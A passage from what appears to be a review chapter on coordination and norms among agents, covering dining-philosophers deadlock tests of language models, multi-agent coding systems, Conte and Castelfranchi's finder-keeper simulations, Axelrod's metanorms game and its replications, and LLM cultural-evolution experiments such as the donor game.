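Both the model and the protocol around it seem to affect whether agents coordinate. Changing the protocol clearly made a large difference for Gemini, but GPT-5.2 did far better than Gemini under the same default protocol. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines coordination rather than the model's capability, though they tested the special instructions and the longer discussions only on Gemini.

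### Taking turns

When the agents move one after another, each can see what the previous one did, and the symmetry disappears. In DPBench, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random player never deadlocked when moving in turn, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60 per cent of episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25 per cent.

Most of Claude's failures were timeouts rather than circular waits, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari count such timeouts as deadlocks. Claude's agents chose to wait in about 36 per cent of their moves, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini's.

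An episode is supposed to count as a deadlock if time runs out before every agent has eaten a target number of meals, but this rule does not seem to have been applied evenly. When Gemini's agents took turns, all five together ate fewer than two meals per episode on average, yet their deadlock rate was zero. A zero deadlock rate in these results therefore doesn't mean that every agent ate.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested later models in a different version of the game. The agents took turns in a random order for five rounds, with instructions to eat as many meals as possible and no mention of the group's total. Over 30 episodes with five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked 10 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 53 per cent. Because the setup also changed, we can't tell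 from these figures whether newer models are better at avoiding deadlock than older ones.

In this version a meal took three turns, one for each fork and one to eat, so no agent could eat more than once in an episode. Claude's five agents ate about 2.6 meals between them and GPT-5.4's ate about 1.4. Mistral-Small 24B's agents deadlocked in only 17 per cent of episodes but ate nothing. The model still earned 0.83 on the researchers' overall score, almost as much as Grok, because most of the score's weight was on avoiding deadlock. Training Qwen3-14B on this score brought no detectable improvement, although the researchers tried only one training run.

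### Coding agents that share a codebase

Programmers now run many agents at once on the same software project, where the agents compete for files and tasks as the philosophers compete for forks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on a single project.

At first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file prevented two agents from claiming the same task.

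The agents held the lock for too long, and sometimes never released it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it first. Some tried to acquire a lock they already held, which can leave an agent waiting for itself, a circular wait with only one member. But most of these failures didn't require a circular wait. If every agent needs the same lock, one agent that fails to release it blocks the rest.

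Even when the lock worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. For example, if each task takes an agent an hour and requires the lock for 20 minutes of that time, the group can complete at most three tasks an hour, however many agents it has, because only one can hold the lock at a time. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account of the same project, Lin adds that further instructions about locking did not help.

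Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but an attempt to change it failed if another agent had changed it in the meantime. An agent could no longer block the others by holding on to the file, and the system became more robust. But the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress.

This resembles free-riding, and members of teams trained on a shared reward can also end up idle, as the section on the Cleanup and Harvest games describes. But nothing in Lin's account suggests that the coding agents gained by leaving hard work to others. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the whole project. Habit may also have played a part. Lin's later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suggests that agents have learned from ordinary programming work to leave the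 core of a codebase alone.

According to Lin, dividing the labour helped. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. In a later version, each worker had its own copy of the code. Cursor also tried sending all finished work through a single agent that checked and combined it, but with hundreds of workers this agent became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it.

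The agents worked for about a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outsiders were sceptical at first, partly because Cursor had published the code without build instructions. After Cursor added them, the programmer Simon Willison built the browser. He reported in a January 2026 post, also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that it displayed pages legibly, with some obvious glitches.

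Still, this is a company's account of its own work, without controls. Cursor changed the agents' models, instructions and organization during the project. The planners may have solved the problem, but much of the improvement may have come from better models and instructions.

The later post comes closer to a controlled comparison. Cursor gave an old and a new version of its system the same task, models and time limit. In the new version, a neutral agent steps in when two workers change the same code, because workers on their own tended either to overwrite the other's change or to abandon their own. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 such conflicts before Cursor stopped it in its second hour, and the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. But the new system differed in many other ways, including how it stored and reviewed code, so we don't know how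 much the neutral agent contributed.

### Controlled tests with coding agents

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, isolated the problem by studying pairs of agents that each receive a request from a different developer. In 85 of their 155 test cases, both requests require changes to the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions fails. A solution that satisfies both developers always exists.

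When a single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests, it satisfied both in 62 per cent of these cases. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so in 16 per cent. Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents' messages generally covered the right things, but the agents often read them too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

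Pairs of agents did better when they took turns, and succeeded in around half the cases. But Mediratta and colleagues note that in a group of 100, each agent would have to wait for 99 others.

In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) found that a shared record of which agent was doing what cut the share of work that repeated another agent's task from 78 per cent to zero, and more than tripled useful output. The record also revealed cases of starvation, in which an agent waited for a lock that others kept taking.

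In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tested a stricter system, in which agents must claim the parts of the code they intend to change before they start writing. This is close to the rule that a philosopher must ask for both forks at once. Across 30 pairs of tasks, each tried three times, the share of attempts in which both tasks succeeded rose from 23 to 50 per cent. But much as with Cursor's lock, the agents mostly ended up working one after another, because the system handled overlapping claims so cautiously.

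## Food gatherers who fight or respect possession

A coding agent that claims part of a codebase can rely on the system to keep others out. If no system enforces the claim, it works only if other agents respect it. Conte and Castelfranchi (1995) simulated this situation with agents that search for food and may attack one another to take it. They wanted to know whether a norm against robbing the owner of food would reduce the fighting.

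### The grid

Fifty agents live on a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off the right side comes back on the left. The grid holds 25 food items that each provide 20 units of strength, and whenever an agent eats one, another appears in a random cell. Each agent starts with 40 units. Moving to a neighbouring cell uses one unit, and standing still uses none.

Agents go for free food first. If there is none nearby, an agent may attack a neighbour that is eating. *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002) describes a later version of the simulation, in which each side loses four units in a fight and the attacker gets the food if it is stronger. A successful thief therefore gains 16 units, provided nobody robs it in turn, while its victim ends up 24 units worse off than if it had eaten in peace. Together they lose eight units, as well as time, because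 the thief has to prepare the food again from the start. In a crowded spot, several agents can keep snatching the same item from one another without anyone eating it.

Conte and Castelfranchi compared three strategies:

- Blind aggression: attack any neighbour that is eating.
- Strategic aggression: attack an eater only if it is no stronger than the attacker.
- The finder-keeper norm: never attack an agent that is eating its own food.

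When a food item appears, it belongs to the agents in that cell and the four cells next to it, so it can have up to five owners. An agent that comes from further away and starts eating has no claim to the food, and even norm-followers may attack that agent.

For each strategy, Conte and Castelfranchi ran 100 matches of 2,000 rounds in which all 50 agents followed that strategy. They measured the agents' average final strength, the inequality between them (the standard deviation of their strength) and the number of attacks.

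| Strategy of all 50 agents | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Finder-keeper norm | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

The norm did best on all three measures. Strategic agents fought half as often as blind ones but ended up less equal, because few agents would attack the strongest, which then grew even stronger.

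Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, rebuilt the simulation with agents that act one after another instead of all at once. Hales's version picked at random which agent acted next. The norm came first on all three measures in both versions. Norm-followers were 18 per cent stronger than strategic agents in the original, 24 per cent in Saam and Harrer's version and 8 per cent in Hales's.

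### Does the norm make agents more equal?

Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that the finder-keeper norm reduces inequality as well as aggression. Saam and Harrer suspected that this was true only of societies that started out fairly equal. They traced the idea to Marx, who held that norms follow the interests of the ruling class.

To test it, they first added inheritance. From time to time, two neighbouring agents pool their strength, die and leave everything to two children. In one version the children inherit equal shares, and in another, one child gets 90 per cent. In the second version, parents with 6,000 and 4,000 units would leave 9,000 to one child and 1,000 to the other.

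In a second set of experiments, strong agents found richer food. An item that landed on an occupied cell was worth 20 + β(s − 40) units, where s is the strength of the agent there and β sets the size of the advantage. For an agent with a strength of 5,000, the item was worth 1,012 units when β was 0.2 and 49,620 when β was 10. An agent could eat only 20 units at a time, so a large item lasted many meals, as a mammoth might feed a family of hunters for weeks.

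The table gives the inequality Saam and Harrer measured. The percentages, calculated from their figures, express this inequality as a share of the agents' average strength.

| Condition | Blind | Strategic | Finder-keeper norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1,690 (35%) | 1,967 (33%) | 404 (5%) |
| Equal inheritance | 202 (4%) | 244 (4%) | 77 (1%) |
| 90:10 inheritance | 7,662 (158%) | 9,304 (156%) | 11,392 (154%) |
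| Richer food for the strong, β = 0.2 | 4,832 (90%) | 6,070 (78%) | 2,275 (27%) |
| Richer food for the strong, β = 10 | 7,651 (115%) | 8,453 (96%) | 7,879 (87%) |

With 90:10 inheritance, the gaps between agents were widest under the norm, and Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm increases inequality in such a society. But norm-followers also had the most strength to pass on, 7,404 units on average compared with 4,852 for blind agents. Relative to average strength, inequality was almost the same under all three strategies.

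So their experiments support the weaker conclusion that the norm prevents inequality caused by robbery, which is most of the inequality under the original rules. The norm doesn't prevent inequality caused by inheritance, and if inheritance is unequal enough, the norm's equalizing effect almost disappears. Whether the norm makes things worse depends on whether we care about absolute or relative gaps.

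### Norm-followers among cheaters

In all these experiments, every agent follows the same strategy. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) put equal numbers of norm-followers and strategic agents, which they call cheaters, on the same grid.

| Population | Cheaters' average strength | Norm-followers' average strength | Average of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
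| All cheaters | 4,727 | – | 4,727 |
| Half cheaters, half norm-followers | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| All norm-followers | – | 5,585 | 5,585 |

Norm-followers in the mixed population ended up with less than half the cheaters' strength. They let a cheater eat its own food in peace, but the cheater robs them whenever they are weak enough. Cheaters did even better here than norm-followers do among themselves, because they were free-riding, benefiting from their neighbours' restraint without showing any. The norm-followers' disadvantage probably also grows over time, because one that has lost strength becomes a safe target for more cheaters.

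Blind attackers exploited the norm less successfully, with 5,221 units compared with 4,124 for the norm-followers, probably because they also attack agents too strong to rob.

The mixed population as a whole was weaker than one made up entirely of cheaters. In Hales's version the two were about equal, at 4,092 and 4,134 units. In both versions, the group gained nothing from having half its members follow the norm.

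### Retaliation and gossip

Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave norm-followers a memory. A norm-follower at first assumes that everyone respects the norm. If another agent robs it of its own food, it marks the robber as a cheater and from then on treats it as a strategic agent would, attacking whenever the cheater is eating and is no stronger than itself. In a further version, norm-followers also gossip by sharing their lists of cheaters with any neighbour they believe to be respectful.

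| What norm-followers can do | Cheaters, 1998 | Norm-followers, 1998 | Cheaters, Hales | Norm-followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remember nor gossip | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| Remember who robbed them | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Remember and gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

Memory alone did not hurt the cheaters. It helped norm-followers considerably in the original but hardly at all in Hales's version. Its effect is limited because each norm-follower has to be robbed by a cheater to learn about it. With 25 of each, that takes 625 robberies. If norm-followers gossip, each cheater has to be caught only once, so 25 robberies could in principle be enough, although the information takes time to spread between neighbours.

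Gossip nearly eliminated the cheaters' lead in the original, leaving them 234 units ahead, less than the usual variation between matches. In Hales's version, they still led by 437 units.

A bad reputation works here as an informal sanction because a cheater that has one loses the protection of its property. Some punishments only leave the punisher worse off, but this one can make up for the punisher's losses, since a norm-follower that robs a weaker cheater gets a meal. Squazzoni, in *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, a review of a 2002 book by Conte and Paolucci, describes a fiercer variant in which norm-followers attack any known cheater, however strong. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that the cautious form of retaliation worked better when the two groups were equal in size, and the fiercer form whenever they were unequal. They also found that norm-followers did better on crowded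 grids than on emptier ones, but never caught up with the cheaters without gossip.

Gossip spread the burden of following the norm more fairly but did not make the population as a whole better off. Compared with memory alone, it left the average cheater 1,005 units worse off and the average norm-follower 970 units better off. In Hales's version, the average across all 50 agents stayed at about 4,100 units with or without memory and gossip, well below the 4,451 reached when everyone follows the norm.

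The group would gain only if cheaters started following the norm. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, suggest that gossip may push them to do so, but these experiments can't show this because the agents never change their strategy. Even if agents could change, cheaters would have little reason to reform, since they do slightly better than norm-followers. More relevant evidence comes from an extension in which agents reproduce. According to Squazzoni, norm-followers multiplied faster than cheaters if children inherited their parents' knowledge of reputations, but the norm was not stable without this inheritance.

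### Whom does the norm protect?

At first the norm protects everyone who owns food, including cheaters. Once norm-followers retaliate, it protects only those they believe follow it too. Unlike agents that share a fishery, these agents can show restraint towards some neighbours and not others, and they use reputation to decide which.

Saam and Harrer object that this is an odd sort of norm. Nobody imposed it on the cheaters, so they can't violate it, and attacks on them are not really sanctions. If the norm does cover everyone's property, its followers break it when they rob a cheater. It might be more accurate to call it a pact between its followers. This objection doesn't change the figures, but it limits how far we can apply them to laws that bind everyone.

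### When the gossip is wrong

In the gossip experiments, every report is true, because a norm-follower marks an agent as a cheater only after that agent has robbed it, and passes its list on without errors. A marked agent can never get off the list, which does no harm as long as cheaters never reform.

Hales made reputations less exact by attaching them to groups. If one member of a group robs a norm-follower, the victim marks the whole group as cheaters.

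| How gossiping norm-followers judge others | Cheaters | Norm-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Individually | 4,317 | 3,880 |
| By ten groups, each all cheaters or all norm-followers | 3,906 | 4,370 |
| By two groups, each all cheaters or all norm-followers | 3,730 | 4,559 |
| By two groups, after one member of each has changed places | 4,146 | 3,993 |

When the groups matched the agents' behaviour, norm-followers overtook the cheaters, because a single robbery warned them about others in the robber's group that had not yet robbed anyone. In further runs with ten such groups, the norm-followers' lead grew when they were in the majority, but cheaters outperformed them when most agents were cheaters.

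Swapping one agent between the two large groups eliminated the advantage. Once the cheater among the norm-followers had robbed someone, its whole group had a bad reputation. Norm-followers then began to rob one another, and soon almost every agent behaved like a cheater.

Conte and Paolucci tested false reports about individuals. As Squazzoni describes their version, a norm-follower may record a stronger neighbour as respectful because it did not attack, even if that neighbour was a cheater that chose not to. Agents also make mistakes when they copy one another's lists, and if two neighbours disagree about another agent, the listener picks one report at random.

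False good reputations helped cheaters a great deal, while false bad reputations did less harm to norm-followers. One likely reason is that the norm still protects a cheater from agents who believe its good reputation, and norm-followers may also trust its reports. Conte and Paolucci conclude that agents should pass on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when they are sure of it. Hales's swap suggests that this advice is dangerous when reputations attach to groups, because one accurate report about a cheater then becomes a false accusation against 24 norm-followers.

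According to Giardini and colleagues, bluffing by cheaters and errors that rate agents too favourably can cancel out the whole benefit of reputation. The success of gossip in the 1998 experiments therefore depends heavily on its accuracy. This weakness is common in such research. In *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, Majewski and Giardini (2025) note that many studies assume agents have near-perfect information, or that gossip spreads like a broadcast.

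A mark on a list also doesn't show whether an agent robbed a neighbour without provocation, in retaliation, or because of a false report. Gossip in ordinary language can include such details. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let self-interested language model agents write whatever they like about one another while playing a game in which each can give up some of its own payoff to help another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation among these agents if they read one another's messages before deciding whether to help.

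## Who pays for punishment: Axelrod's norms game

On the food grid, a norm-follower that attacked a known cheater could win a meal. Punishers seldom benefit so directly. A student who reports a cheating classmate makes an enemy, while everyone who took the exam honestly benefits. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a society in which punishers always lose something by punishing, to see whether a norm could survive there.

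### The game

Axelrod's norms game has 20 agents. Each has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which can take any of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect. The probability that any given agent will see the defection is S, a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows S and defects if S is lower than its boldness. Any agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

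| Event | Effect on an agent's score |
|---|---|
| It defects | +3 |
| Another agent defects | −1 |
| Another agent punishes it | −9 |
| It punishes another agent | −2 |

Suppose an agent with a boldness of 4/7, or about 0.57, gets an opportunity to defect with S = 0.3. Since 0.3 is less than 0.57, it defects, gaining 3 points while the other 19 agents lose 1 each. On average, about six of them will see it. If two of those six punish, the defector ends up with 3 − 18 = −15 points, the two punishers with −3 each and the other 17 with −1 each. The group loses 38 points, compared with 16 if nobody had punished. Punishment therefore helps the group only if it discourages later defections.

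The agents have a lot to gain from discouraging defection. If all 20 agents always defect and nobody punishes, each gains 3 points per round and loses 19. If nobody defects, everyone stays at zero.

A defector can expect 3 − 171 × S × V points, where V is the average vengefulness of the other 19 agents and 171 is 19 × 9. The traits start at random values, so V is about one half at first, and defecting then gains points on average only if S is below about 3.5 per cent.

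Each generation lasts four rounds. An agent that scores at least one standard deviation above the average then leaves two offspring with the same traits, one that scores at least one standard deviation below it leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The simulation stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when the program copies it. About one digit flips per generation in the whole population, but a single flip can raise an agent's boldness from 0 to 4/7.

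Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. In two runs, the norm collapsed, leaving agents with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. In two others, both traits ended up low. Only one run ended with vengeful agents that rarely defected.

### Why vengefulness decays

The runs in which both traits were low had probably stopped too early to show the long-run outcome. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the game in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm collapsed almost every time.

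Boldness falls first, because bold agents lose heavily when average vengefulness is around one half. A few defections still occur, and an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes one. Second-order free-riders, which never punish, avoid this loss but are just as well protected by the deterrence that punishers provide. Their slightly higher scores let their strategy spread, so vengefulness falls too.

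For a while agents rarely defect, because hardly any are bold enough to exploit the lack of punishment. Then a mutation produces a bold agent. If it defects at all four opportunities and nobody punishes it, it gains 12 points while each of the others loses 4. It leaves two offspring, which have the same advantage over the rest, and soon everyone defects.

A vengeful mutant can't reverse this. Surrounded by 19 agents that always defect, it would see about 38 of their 76 defections per generation and lose 76 points by punishing them. Each defector would lose only about 18 points, so the mutant would score far lower than the defectors.

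### Punishing those who look away

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the other 18 agents, not counting the defector, may notice this, again with probability S, and punish that agent with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. As before, the punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

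In the original game, an agent lost no points by leaving a defection unpunished. Now it loses an expected 18 × 9 × S × V = 162 × S × V points by doing so, while it still loses 2 by punishing the defector. With S = 0.3 and V = 0.5, the expected loss is about 24 points. The agent loses fewer points by not punishing only if S × V is below 1/81.

With the metanorm, all five of Axelrod's runs ended with high vengefulness and low boldness. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

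### The result reverses

Galan and Izquierdo repeated this experiment too. After 100 generations the norm had taken hold in nearly every run, as Axelrod found. After hundreds of thousands of generations, it had collapsed in nearly 70 per cent of runs, according to *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015).

The metanorm stops working when defection becomes too rare. Agents with very low boldness defect only when almost nobody will see them. If S is 0.5 per cent, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can expect to lose only 0.8 points, even if everyone else is fully vengeful, because hardly anyone will notice its failure to punish. It would lose 2 points by punishing.

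If nobody defects, every agent scores zero regardless of its vengefulness, and chance alone determines which agents leave more offspring. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a population in which average vengefulness fell this way from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. It could equally have risen, but over a million generations it will sometimes fall very low, and a single bold mutant can then take over.

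For the same reason, the initial conditions that Axelrod emphasized don't matter in the long run. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so every run eventually spends the same share of its time in collapse. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a mathematical note on the game, adds that initial conditions would matter without mutation, because a population whose agents all had the same strategy could never change. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed mutation, the first generation decided the outcome, and some populations got stuck with agents that were both vengeful and bold.

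Small changes to the rules also made a large difference:

| Change to the metanorms game | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | Norm usually collapses |
| Costs of punishing non-punishers, to both sides, cut to a tenth | Collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Holds in almost all runs |
| Mutation rate cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent | Collapses much sooner |
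| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapse almost certain |

Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller losses more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who fail to complain about it. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model*, reply that collapse is unsurprising with losses this small. An agent that looks away now loses 0.9 points each time another agent punishes it, so giving up 2 points to punish a defector is worthwhile only if the agent expects at least three such punishments for looking away.

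A greater temptation to defect can protect the norm because agents then defect at somewhat higher values of S. If everyone is fully vengeful, the boldness that evolution favours rises from about 2.4 to 6.5 per cent. More agents see each defection, those that see one and don't punish it are more likely to be caught, and vengefulness remains an advantage. A norm may therefore last longer if agents break it often than if they hardly ever do.

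Even the 70 per cent depends on a detail that Axelrod left open. When all agents have the same score, each is both average and one standard deviation above average, because the standard deviation is zero. Galan and Izquierdo gave every agent two offspring in this case and then removed half at random, which adds much random variation. Mahmoud and colleagues gave each agent one offspring instead, and only 128 of 1,000 runs collapsed. In their version, cutting the mutation rate to 0.1 per cent raised the collapse rate to 40 per cent, but cutting it to 0.01 per cent prevented collapse, a pattern they could not explain.

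We therefore can't use these simulations to estimate how likely a norm is to collapse in any real society. But the weakness that causes collapse does not depend on the exact settings. A successful norm removes the occasions for punishment, and without them selection can't favour agents who punish.

### One trait or two?

The metanorm works in Axelrod's game because vengefulness governs both decisions, so an agent cannot punish defectors without also punishing those who look away. Without that link, the metanorm would seem to have the same problem as the norm it supports, since punishing those who look away also costs 2 points and nobody punishes an agent for failing to do so.

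Suppose we split vengefulness into two traits, one for punishing defectors and one for punishing agents who see a defection and look away. Take a defection with S = 0.3 in a population where half of those who see a defection punish it. On average, about 5.4 of the 18 other agents see it, and 2.7 of them look away. An agent that enforces the metanorm catches about 0.8 agents looking away, on average, and loses 1.6 points punishing them. An agent that punishes only defectors avoids this loss and faces no penalty for doing so. We would expect its strategy to spread until nobody enforces the metanorm. Looking away would then be safe again, and the norm would decay as in the original game.

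Galan and Izquierdo also conclude that the norm is unlikely to last without a strong link between the tendency to punish cheaters and the tendency to punish those who let them go unpunished. The link may be realistic for people, whose anger at a cheater may extend to those who tolerate the cheating. But a programmer can give an artificial agent one rule without the other, and an owner who wants to save costs has a reason to want this.

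### Agents that learn

Axelrod's model also needs someone to remove unsuccessful agents and copy successful ones. Nobody can do this in a file-sharing network whose members run their own programs, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for ways for agents to improve their own strategies.

Letting poorly performing agents copy the best one worked for 100 rounds but failed over a million. The top scorer was often an agent that had avoided the cost of punishing others and had broken the norm without being caught, so copying it spread behavior that undermined the norm. When poorly performing agents instead copied a random agent with an above-average score, the norm survived in every run of a million rounds.

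But these agents could still punish others for ignoring a defection that they themselves had not seen. When Mahmoud and colleagues required the punishers to have seen the defection, the norm became unstable again. Copying also requires agents to know one another's private strategies.

Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, in *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model*, removed both assumptions. Each agent separately tracks its gains and losses from defecting, punishing and looking away. If its total for the round is below average, it adjusts its boldness and vengefulness by 1/7. It becomes less bold if defecting lost it points and bolder otherwise. It becomes less vengeful if punishing lost it more points than looking away, and more vengeful otherwise. Occasionally it tries a random strategy instead. The norm held in all 1,000 runs of a million rounds.

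This may be partly because of how the rule handles a lack of evidence. An agent that had no chance to punish or look away has zero in both accounts, and it becomes more vengeful if its total is below average. In Axelrod's version, its vengefulness could drift in either direction. The agents also still need to know the average score, which might not be available in a real network. And because a single trait still governs both kinds of punishment, the experiment doesn't show that the norm would survive if agents could choose each kind separately.

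### Strategies written as sentences

Axelrod's agents consist of two numbers. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) replaces them with seven copies of GPT-4 that take a test and then discuss the results. An agent earns about 50 points for taking the test honestly and about 30 more if it cheats. All agents can see who cheated, and during the discussion an agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. These are Axelrod's payoffs multiplied by ten, although the paper lists no loss to the others when an agent cheats.

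The instructions first gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness out of seven. Groups with high levels of both punished the most, although in some of their ten runs everyone punished everyone else and in others nobody punished at all. In two runs where almost everyone cheated, agents that punished cheating were themselves punished, apparently because the others saw them as disrupting order. In two more, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheater.

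Horiguchi and colleagues present this as the emergence of metanorms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a framework for testing how well language models understand social reactions, defines metanorms broadly as shared expectations about who will punish, how and in what relationships. Horiguchi's agents punished those who did not tolerate cheating. This may fit the broad definition, but it is the opposite of Axelrod's metanorm, under which agents punish those who tolerate it.

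In a further experiment, each agent's strategy was a personality description of about ten words. Successful descriptions passed to the next generation, and GPT-4 rephrased them to create variation. Over 40 generations, cheaters quickly disappeared in two of the five trials, while another trial ended with many. With only five trials, each shorter than Axelrod's misleading runs, we can't tell which outcomes would have lasted.

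### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a different dilemma. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can't expect repayment from the recipient. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units each if everyone always gave everything, but only 10 if nobody gave.

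Donors see what share of its resources the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. They can then refuse to help agents that were stingy. Refusing doesn't directly reduce their own resources, but it may look like stinginess to the next donor who sees the record. Information about earlier partners matters because a workable norm has to excuse agents that refuse to help the undeserving.

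Second-order free-riders exist here too, as agents that give to everyone, including the stingy. As long as nobody is stingy, they do exactly as well as agents that discriminate, so their numbers can drift upwards until stingy agents can safely return. Axelrod's metanorm collapsed because of the same weakness.

Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. After every generation, the six agents with the highest scores survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this ten-generation process five times with each of three models.

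Cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o in all five runs. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash became more generous for a while and then crashed. In one example, a first-generation GPT-4o strategy opened with a donation of 20 per cent, and a tenth-generation one opened with 6 per cent. A tenth-generation Claude strategy opened with 62 per cent and based later donations on a weighted average of the recipient's last donation and those of two earlier donors, with a penalty if the recipient had given less than 24 per cent.

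Claude's agents failed to build cooperation in two of the five runs. The average donation in the first generation was 44 and 47 per cent in those runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations must pass a threshold for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to establish this.

They also tried a version in which donors could pay to take twice that amount from a recipient. Gemini's agents did so in about 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's agents became richer on average but punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. If that figure covers all the games, it amounts to about four punishments in five runs. The threat of punishment may have helped, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement may have been chance.

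### Did cooperation evolve?

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore rise or fall because of how a model rewrites strategies, even if selection had no effect. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a neutral condition, in which strategies change without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan for them.

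The three models in the donor game are now several generations old. Willis and colleagues, who found that their larger groups drifted towards selfishness, used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in their public goods and common-pool games, but not in their third, the collective-risk game.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) questions what such experiments can reveal about language models. Vallinder and Hughes tell their agents to maximize their units, and both they and Horiguchi and colleagues let the highest scorers spread, so the results follow largely from payoffs the experimenter chose. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have no score, only an instruction to get a good deal and a trained tendency to be helpful to the seller.

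Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. Behaviour should become more alike across the group, repeated runs under similar conditions should be able to settle on different patterns, and the pattern should disappear if agents can no longer reward or punish one another, unless they have internalized it. The contrast between Claude's successful and failed runs suggests that the donor game might pass the second test. The evidence on the third is only partial. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step back instead of three, cooperation among Claude's agents increased less, and Gemini's gains vanished. A fuller test would hide the agents' past behaviour altogether, so that donors could not treat the generous and the stingy differently.

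## Agents that decide whether to meet an obligation

Axelrod's agents defect whenever the chance of being seen falls below a fixed number, their boldness, regardless of how large the penalty is or whether anyone will impose it. An agent that knows its obligations can take both into account. It can treat the authority behind an obligation as another player and try to predict how that player will respond to a violation.

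Boella and van der Torre's *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* models the decision whether to meet an obligation as a game. Independent providers in a community have agreed to share resources such as files. A user wants access to a file, a provider controls it, and a community authority makes rules for the providers. Nobody can force a provider to serve a user, so the authority has to rely on obligations and sanctions such as exclusion from the community.

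### What an obligation contains

*Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms* (Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos) divides an obligation into five parts and illustrates them with a student who borrows a library book.

| Part | In the library |
|---|---|
| Condition | The student has borrowed a book |
| Who is bound | The student |
| To whom | The library |
| What the agent must do | Return the book |
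| Deadline | One week later |

The obligation takes effect when the condition becomes true. If the student still has the book at the deadline, the student has violated the obligation. The student would rather keep the book for two weeks, until a project is due. Oren and colleagues point out that an obligation expresses the preference of the party to whom an agent owes it, and that the agent may have no interest in complying.

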